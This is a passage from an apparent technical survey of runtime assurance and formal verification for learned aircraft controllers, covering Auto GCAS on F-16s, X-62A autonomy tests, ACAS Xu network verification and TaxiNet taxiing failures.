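Their method trains the switching rule itself by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards. The rule earns a reward whenever it uses the untrusted controller and receives a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They calculate a penalty large enough that no later reward can make up for it. For 400-step episodes with their settings, it is roughly 1,500 times the greatest reward for one step. They prove that if a safe rule exists, the rule with the highest total score is safe and makes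 the best use of the untrusted controller.

In three of five simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller ran for more of the time under the learned rules than under a method based on reachable sets. When an aircraft followed another among obstacles, that controller ran 89% of the time under the learned rules and 48% under the reachable-set method. It ran less under the learned rules in the other two scenarios, with 53% compared with 78% for ground vehicles and an obstacle, and 47% compared with 54% for a fleet of four followers. No safety violations occurred under the learned rules in 100 random trials of each scenario.

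The theorem applies to the best possible rule and does not cover these trained neural networks, which may fall short of it, as the lower figures show. Miller and colleagues chose among networks that had been safe in simulation, so the evidence for their safety comes from testing. In SOTER, the decision module is the part that engineers can trust because they have proved it. Using a learned module instead improves performance but loses that proof, unless someone verifies the network separately.

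None of these designs handles obstacles that move unpredictably. In the tests with several robots or aircraft, the same software controlled all of them, and Miller's followers tracked a leader on a set course. Probabilistic requirements also remained an open problem. Miller and colleagues extend their theorem to systems with random behaviour, but a safe rule must still have zero probability of entering an unsafe state, so the theorem cannot express a requirement that a drone avoid collisions with a probability of, say, 99.99%.

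## Fighter aircraft that override their pilots

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, or nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

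The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this rescue and returns to Auto GCAS throughout. Kerianne Hobbs works at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed and tested the system.

### From prediction to pull-up

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller. Its safe controller has a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g. While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if this manoeuvre started now. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a buffer. The pilot stays in control unless the path meets the buffered terrain. If it does, the system performs the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, and then returns control.

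Pilots often dive on purpose, so the system does not intervene just because the aircraft is descending. It checks whether the recovery manoeuvre would still work. Hobbs and colleagues call such designs implicit because they do not compute the whole set of safe states in advance. A set that covered every speed, attitude and hillside could be too large to compute, but predicting one path takes only a short simulation.

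Suppose an F-16 is diving towards flat ground at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and recovers with a 5g pull. Gravity cancels about 1g of the pull, leaving about 39 metres per second squared to bend the path upwards. At constant speed, the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses about 300 metres of height before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 140 metres, so the manoeuvre has to start at least about 440 metres above the ground.

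The system also must not act too early. Its developers measured this by "time available", which is zero when the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety. The developers used these results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. The diving F-16 loses about 210 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act somewhere between 650 and 440 metres above the ground.

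### Why needless rescues matter

The main requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem odd for a collision avoidance system, but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance.

A needless pull-up can be dangerous, for instance while the aircraft is refuelling from a tanker. The system therefore stays inactive during refuelling and landing, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. The pilot can also fly with a normal level of protection, which suits most flying, or one with smaller buffers, so that the system does not keep interrupting deliberate low-level flight.

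Pilots can turn the system off, which is one reason why avoiding false activations matters as much as safety. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Suppose a system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but false activations lead pilots to leave it off for a third of their flying. It then prevents only about 65% of collisions, so a system that prevents 90% and always stays on would save more lives.

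False alarms can also outnumber rescues, because real emergencies are rare. By AFRL's count, Auto GCAS saved ten aircraft in roughly its first six years, or fewer than two a year across a fleet of several hundred. If each of 600 aircraft had pulled up needlessly once a year, pilots would have experienced more than 300 false alarms for every rescue. Lift doors, by contrast, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm delays passengers by only a few seconds and they can usually take the stairs.

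### Flight tests and lives saved

In theory, the method behind Auto GCAS is safe for the same reason as the stored command lists of the black-box Simplex design. Both allow a command only if a recovery that stays safe for ever would still be available afterwards. A real aircraft meets this condition only approximately. It may deviate from the predicted path, and the error can grow with longer predictions. The computer checks separate points along the path, which does not strictly rule out a collision between them. The manoeuvre also ends by returning control to a pilot who may still be unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers verified the manoeuvre in advance, but present no proof for the complete system in service.

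Most of the published evidence comes from flight tests. AFRL's tests, which ended in autumn 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If every pull-up had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would be below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to dives like those in the tests. The system also had an economic case, since a researcher named Mapes had calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

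By 2016 the Air Force had installed Auto GCAS on more than 600 F-16s, and the F-35 received it in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and claims the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The count of saves cannot confirm that percentage because it excludes any crashes the system failed to prevent. It also excludes needless activations, so it does not show how well the fleet has met the 1.5-second criterion.

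### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft and test experimental controllers. In December 2022, developers in a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution loaded it with learned controllers, which they call agents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents flew it several times over several days, less than three years after such agents first fought simulated dogfights.

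The programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres against human-piloted F-16s and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents, and according to Defense News (2024) they never had to take over the flying.

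*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis of a hypothetical test, describes a further protection on the X-62A. The aircraft's simulation system confines experiments to part of the F-16's flight envelope, its permitted range of flight conditions. If an experiment breaks a limit, a safety trip turns off the experimental controller and the aircraft flies like an ordinary F-16 again. This happens well inside the F-16's own limits, so the safety pilot has room to recover.

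For their hypothetical test, in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation with another aircraft, they add a safety filter between the network and these trips. The filter restricts how fast the jet can use up h, its margin to a limit, such as the distance to the edge of the test area. The maximum permitted rate falls as h shrinks and reaches zero at the limit. If that rate were a tenth of the margin per second, a jet 1,000 metres from the edge could approach it at up to 100 metres per second, but at 200 metres it could approach at only 20. A jet cannot fly that slowly, so it would have to turn almost parallel to the edge. The engineers must define h so that the jet can always make the turn in time.

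The dogfights are limited test evidence, though Kohler's article presents them as proof that aircraft can use this kind of AI safely. Even if no safety pilot needed to intervene in 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights at 95% confidence. The software also kept changing, so the flights were not 21 trials of one system. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips acted. The flights are stronger evidence that engineers can test unproved agents in a real fighter with independent limits and a human pilot as backup.

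### From simulated targets to live sensors

A safety filter called Guardrails, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), was tested on the X-62A in September 2024. It predicts a backup manoeuvre, much as Auto GCAS does, but intervenes gradually. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's according to a number λ, which runs from 0 (pilot only) to 1 (backup only). To set λ, the filter finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path and checks that the path ends in a state where the backup can keep the aircraft safe.

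In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. This tested Guardrails harder than a well-behaved agent would have. The theory guarantees safety for a model of the aircraft, and the flights are evidence that the model was good enough. However, the flights tested Guardrails only with a human pilot and with altitude limits and boundaries that did not move.

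The 2025 paper *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* criticised the X-62A tests on different grounds, noting that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since begun to address the lack of real-world sensors. In December 2025 it announced an upgrade of the aircraft's computing and mission systems, which Kohler presents in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* as infrastructure for testing autonomy.

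In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. Lockheed supplied the sensor and the agents, but the Test Pilot School joined it in announcing the results. The same month, the school tested new safety rules on the X-62 VISTA. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, these rules should keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set, but the article gives no results for them.

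In July 2026, DARPA announced that a learned agent had also begun flying an F-16 from a group converted under a programme called VENOM. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls without changing the F-16's core software (Taylor, 2026, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). A pilot still sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Later tests will involve several aircraft at once.

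### Another aircraft

Auto GCAS could enter service because its task was narrow. It guards against one hazard, which one manoeuvre usually avoids, and the terrain is fixed and mapped. Another aircraft's position is harder to predict. If its pilot can turn at 9g, it could be almost 400 metres from its expected position after three seconds. A system that allowed for every such turn would intervene early and often, violating the nuisance criterion, while one that assumed a steady course could intervene too late. The closest dogfight passes are at 2,000 feet, a distance an aircraft flying at 1,200 miles per hour covers in little more than a second.

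Auto ACAS, the corresponding system for avoiding other aircraft, chooses among nine manoeuvres instead of one. In a 2015 test on the aircraft later named the X-62A, Auto ACAS only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. In the hypothetical formation test, Hobbs and colleagues simplify the problem by having the lead aircraft fly a planned route with limited deviations. If any other traffic comes close, the safety pilot takes over.

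*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) goes further in simulation, using a safety filter to keep an aircraft flown by a learned controller clear of other traffic and inside a boundary. The researchers designed the filter for a simple aircraft model, then tested it on a detailed model of the X-62A, where they prevented violations by tuning the filter's parameters. A proof for the simple model does not cover the tuned filter on the detailed one.

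### A fault in the sensors

A recovery system can also cause a crash if its information is wrong. The inertial navigation system measures the aircraft's orientation. If it fails, even correct software could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and stays inactive when it detects a fault. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common software checks, one for missing signals and one for values outside a reasonable range.

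Staying inactive when a sensor fails is reasonable because a trained pilot is normally flying the aircraft and can look out of the window. It would not help a pilot who passed out while a sensor was broken, but the two rarely happen together. With a learned agent in control and nobody on board, the same response would leave an unproved controller without protection. A monitor left on without reliable data would be no better. Such an aircraft needs independent sensors, or a backup that works without the failed one. The intercepts of April 2026 do not resolve this problem, since Lockheed Martin reports successes with live sensor data but no tests with faulty or misleading data.

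### No safe manoeuvre

Runtime assurance keeps a system out of unrecoverable states, so it cannot save an aircraft that is already too low and fast to pull up. This could happen if the pilot had turned Auto GCAS off, or if the aircraft was flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. In the second case, the system can only alert the pilot to the low speed.

Several hazards together can leave an aircraft with no escape, even if it could avoid each one alone. Suppose an F-16 has a ridge ahead and another aircraft just above it. A pull-up would clear the ridge and a descent would avoid the aircraft, but there may be no manoeuvre that does both. Two separate monitors, one for each hazard, could each report that a recovery was still available. SOTER's composition theorem does not apply here, because it requires modules to control different outputs and both recoveries use the same control surfaces.

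Engineers have tried two approaches to handling several dangers at once. An integrated system chooses only among manoeuvres that avoid both the ground and other aircraft. It can find better solutions than separate systems, but Hobbs and colleagues warn of a large increase in cost and development time. AFRL was developing an integrated system for fighters, but it had not entered service when the laboratory reported its tenth saved aircraft. The other approach keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. This makes each monitor easier to verify, but the aircraft might break a lower-priority limit while it avoids the ground. That may be acceptable if it only leaves its test area, but not if it hits another aircraft.

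A fighter in no immediate danger can fall back on a safe circling pattern, as long as it has fuel and the airspace stays clear. In the X-62A and VENOM tests, the pilot on board handles the cases that the automatic fallbacks do not cover. The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take over.

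## A collision-avoidance network checked by proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft nearby, called the intruder. Researchers have tried to prove properties of ACAS Xu's learned component itself, whereas SOTER and Auto GCAS keep an untrusted controller within limits without examining how it works.

### From one table to 45 networks

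ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace the one that all large airliners carry today. Its designers treated encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and computed in advance how good each piece of advice would be in each situation. The resulting table of scores is more than 2 gigabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) mention concern that certified aircraft computers may not have enough memory for it.

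Neural networks can approximate the table in much less space. In simulation they performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The developers split the table into parts and trained a small network on each to make the networks as fast as a table lookup. The 45 small networks need less than 3 megabytes in total.

Each network covers one of five possible values for the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice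 with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a network responds to a continuous range of inputs and could give bad advice for inputs that were not tested.

The networks are research prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the decision logic of ACAS Xu still consists of large tables, and proposes a way to compress them without neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HCAS and VCAS, two open-source sets of networks for horizontal and vertical advice, as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

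### Two properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Each defines a region of inputs and a condition on the scores. Two of them are:

- Property 3: If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest.
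- Property 8: If the aircraft have ample vertical separation and the previous advice was "weak left", the network advises either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The intruder is behind and to the right, at most 60,760 feet away, and on nearly the same heading. Both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. One of the two permitted options must have the lowest score.

A verifier searches the region for a violation, which is an input that leads to forbidden scores. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

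### Two cases for every neuron

Every hidden neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if that is positive (active) or zero if it is not (inactive). Once each neuron's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but verification is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

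Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5). The output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the property is that y never exceeds 0.6. Two neurons give four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 0.5 | x, so at most 0.5 |
| active | active | x from 0.5 to 1 | x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |
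| inactive | active | none, since x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5 | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. But 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

### How Reluplex searched the cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the total coming in and one for the output, and at first doesn't require them to satisfy the ReLU equation. It then repeatedly corrects values that break a limit or a ReLU equation, although each correction may cause another violation. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a neuron only after correcting that neuron five times.

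Reluplex also tightens the limits on the variables after each step, which often shows whether a neuron is active without a split. In the example, it would search for an input with y above 0.6. Because y = h₁ − h₂ and h₂ is never negative, h₁ must be above 0.6. The first neuron is therefore active, and x is above 0.6. Then x − 0.5 is positive, so the second neuron is also active. But when both neurons are active, y is 0.5, which contradicts the requirement that y be above 0.6, so no violation exists.

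On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons often decided all the others. Reluplex was run on 171 combinations of network and property, covering ten properties. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
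| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. Correct advice in one region each | 4 proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
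| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11 hours |

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the specification was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

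### Bounds that avoid splitting

Newer tools first calculate bounds on the output, and split only if the bounds are inconclusive. The simplest method gives each neuron an interval. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This is too loose to show that y stays below 0.6, because the intervals don't record how h₁ and h₂ are related. For y to reach 1, we would need both h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is 0.5.

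Sloping lines preserve some of it. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never falls below the line (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and shows that y is at most 0.75. That would prove a limit of 0.8 without any splits, but not 0.6. A flat lower line would give a bound of 1, and one twice as steep would give 1.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten the bound.

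If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits on a neuron and calculates new bounds for each half, a method called branch and bound. Suppose it splits on h₁. If x is 0 or less, both neurons and the network output zero. If x is 0 or more, h₁ equals x exactly, and using x − 0.5 as the lower line for h₂ gives y ≤ 0.5. Both halves satisfy the property, so the tool does not need to split on h₂. Some tools also use dependencies between neurons to rule out combinations. Here, h₂ cannot be active while h₁ is inactive. VENUS, which researchers at Imperial College London developed with DARPA funding under Assured Autonomy, uses such dependencies to shorten its search.

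### The 2026 competition

An annual competition compares these tools on equally priced cloud computers. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) found in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combined line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

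The organisers also ran SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates line bounds without splitting. It produced 544 proofs. That count understates what bounds alone can do, because several benchmarks leave out questions that simple bounds can settle.

ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. Each of its 186 questions has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex spent more than a day on some proofs. Many old questions no longer distinguish good tools from poor ones, so another benchmark uses older networks, including some from ACAS Xu, rewritten into equivalent networks that are harder to verify.

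The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The questions about it are narrow, such as whether changing one pixel of a given photograph can change its classification. Factors other than size can also make verification difficult. In separate runs on six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, and for one classifier it failed on 14%.

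### Wrong answers from the verifiers

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see whether it violates the property. This check can't detect the error if every tool wrongly reports a proof.

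Two benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard search methods. The other consists of networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers.

Ladner and colleagues count wrong results together with missing counterexamples, so their totals don't measure unsoundness alone. They list 955 such cases for a new tool called Agate, whose author blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck, which finished second. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. A long-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust the checker but not the much larger verifier.

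### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network. If two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, rounding could change which one the system selects.

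Rounding also affects the verifier. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. Their program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

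In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. If the output meets its limits only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers no longer treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. The outcome of a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

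Engineers can close much of this gap by proving a property with a margin. If the score for "clear of conflict" always exceeds another score by at least 0.01, and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, the property also holds for the running code. They still need to establish that rounding limit for the onboard computer.

### From the network to the aircraft

Even a perfect proof about the network does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. An immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The VerticalCAS benchmark, a test case based on the vertical networks, defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the aircraft in property 3 are at the same height,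 the network can satisfy the property without preventing a near mid-air collision.

Safety depends on the network giving good advice early enough and continuing to do so as the aircraft responds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the 45 networks do this from every starting position.

Bak and Tran (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed an approximation of the closed loop that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid, and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. A failure under such favourable assumptions is stronger evidence about real flight than a proof of safety would have been, because real encounters include both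 easy ones like these and harder ones.

### Reachable sets for a closed loop

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They calculate bounds on the network's output over that set, then compute where any command within those bounds could take the aircraft before the next decision. The result becomes the starting set for the next step, and the property holds if no set along the way contains an unsafe state.

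Each step adds some looseness, and the next step builds on it. Suppose a drone is up to 1 metre to either side of its route, and every second its network moves it back by half its distance from the route. A tool might calculate one interval for the position, which is within 1 metre of the route, and a separate one for the correction, which is at most half a metre either way. This loses the fact that the correction always points towards the route, so the computed range after one second extends to 1.5 metres on either side. After ten seconds the real drone is within a millimetre of its route, but the computed range extends to 58 metres on either side.

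Better tools use formulas that link the command to the position, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces. Training the network differently can also help. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results of a friendly competition for closed-loop tools. One task was to show that a robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds for a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

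### What the closed-loop tools can prove

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder's altitude and is descending. It receives new advice every second and must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. If the initial descent rate is 19.5 feet per second, CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, prove that the aircraft maintains this separation. At 22.5 feet per second, it does so if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst.

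At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the tools find violations either way, but these do not necessarily show a flaw in the networks. At 28.5 feet per second, the strongest climb the benchmark allows would leave the aircraft at most 97 feet above the intruder after two seconds, so no advice could satisfy the property. At 25.5 feet per second, no advice could satisfy it from the lowest starting height. A violation also does not mean a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

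The result can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. In a pendulum test, three tools assumed that the network updates its command every twentieth of a second, and they proved the property. A fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and it found a violation.

Verification tools can still fail on small controllers. Simulations of a spacecraft approaching another for 40 seconds looked stable, but CORA's reachable sets grew too large to prove anything. JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of starting speeds. The controller that balances a pole on a cart makes 50 decisions per second for ten seconds, and CORA could verify it only for a smaller set of starting states.

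The 2026 competition used the same 12 benchmarks as the 2025 one, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same set of verified and unsolved cases, although JuliaReach became faster on several. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. None of them takes camera images as input, which would add the camera and the scene in front of it to the control loop.

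## An aircraft that taxis by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Boeing developed it as an experimental prototype for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, and several research groups have used it to study machines that steer using cameras. The camera is on the right wing and points forward along the runway. The network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway, from each image. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

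TaxiNet takes pixels as input, whereas the ACAS Xu networks take distances, angles and speeds. Even a small version that takes 8-by-16-pixel grey images, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs. Nobody can write down which of these images show a runway, so the network, like the farm robot's person detector, has no complete specification.

The behaviour of the whole aircraft is easier to specify. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Under this system-level specification, a wrong estimate counts as a failure only if it makes the aircraft exceed that limit.

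### Searching for failures in a simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for such failures with the Berkeley tools VerifAI and Scenic. A Scenic program describes a range of situations, and VerifAI picks one to test. The flight simulator X-Plane renders the camera images and moves the aircraft, and VerifAI measures how well the run met the specification. VerifAI can use the result to choose the next situation.

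Their Scenic program covered the hours from 6 am to 6 pm and six types of cloud. It rained in a third of the runs, and only with clouds that can bring rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Because many runs began far from the centreline, the group relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. VerifAI scores each run by its margin, so a run that settles within 0.5 metres of the line scores 1, and a violation scores below zero.

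In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time. The group then repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures.

Plotting the scores against each condition revealed several causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Its erratic results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the runway was bright. The group noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

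The Berkeley researchers found these weaknesses without being told which images Boeing had used for training. They then retrained the network on images from their own Scenic program, keeping the number of training images the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random selection from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
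| Evenly spread selection | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Much of the improvement came from covering more conditions, since the amount of data did not change. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud cover. At the crossing, even the last network usually strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. When the group continued training the network that had met the requirement in 82% of runs, adding images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%.

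Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they had completed only one round of searching and retraining. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program. The original network would have failed less often at an airport that operated only around noon, and more often at one with many crossings.

The same simulations can supply training data for a runtime monitor. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues cut each simulated run into short windows and label each window by what happens a few steps later. A learning algorithm then produces a monitor that predicts trouble early enough for a human or another trusted controller to take over. The monitor may use only what the aircraft can measure reliably in service, such as the weather and the time of day. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving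 out the camera image and the network's estimate, since these are the data in doubt. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (2026), by Luque-Cerpa, Wang, Torfah, Seshia and colleagues, extends this combination of search and monitoring with a framework for learning monitors that take account of context.

### Monitors with their own sensors

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, took a different approach under Assured Autonomy. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a version of the Simplex architecture in which TaxiNet steers and three conventional monitors estimate the cross-track error independently of it.

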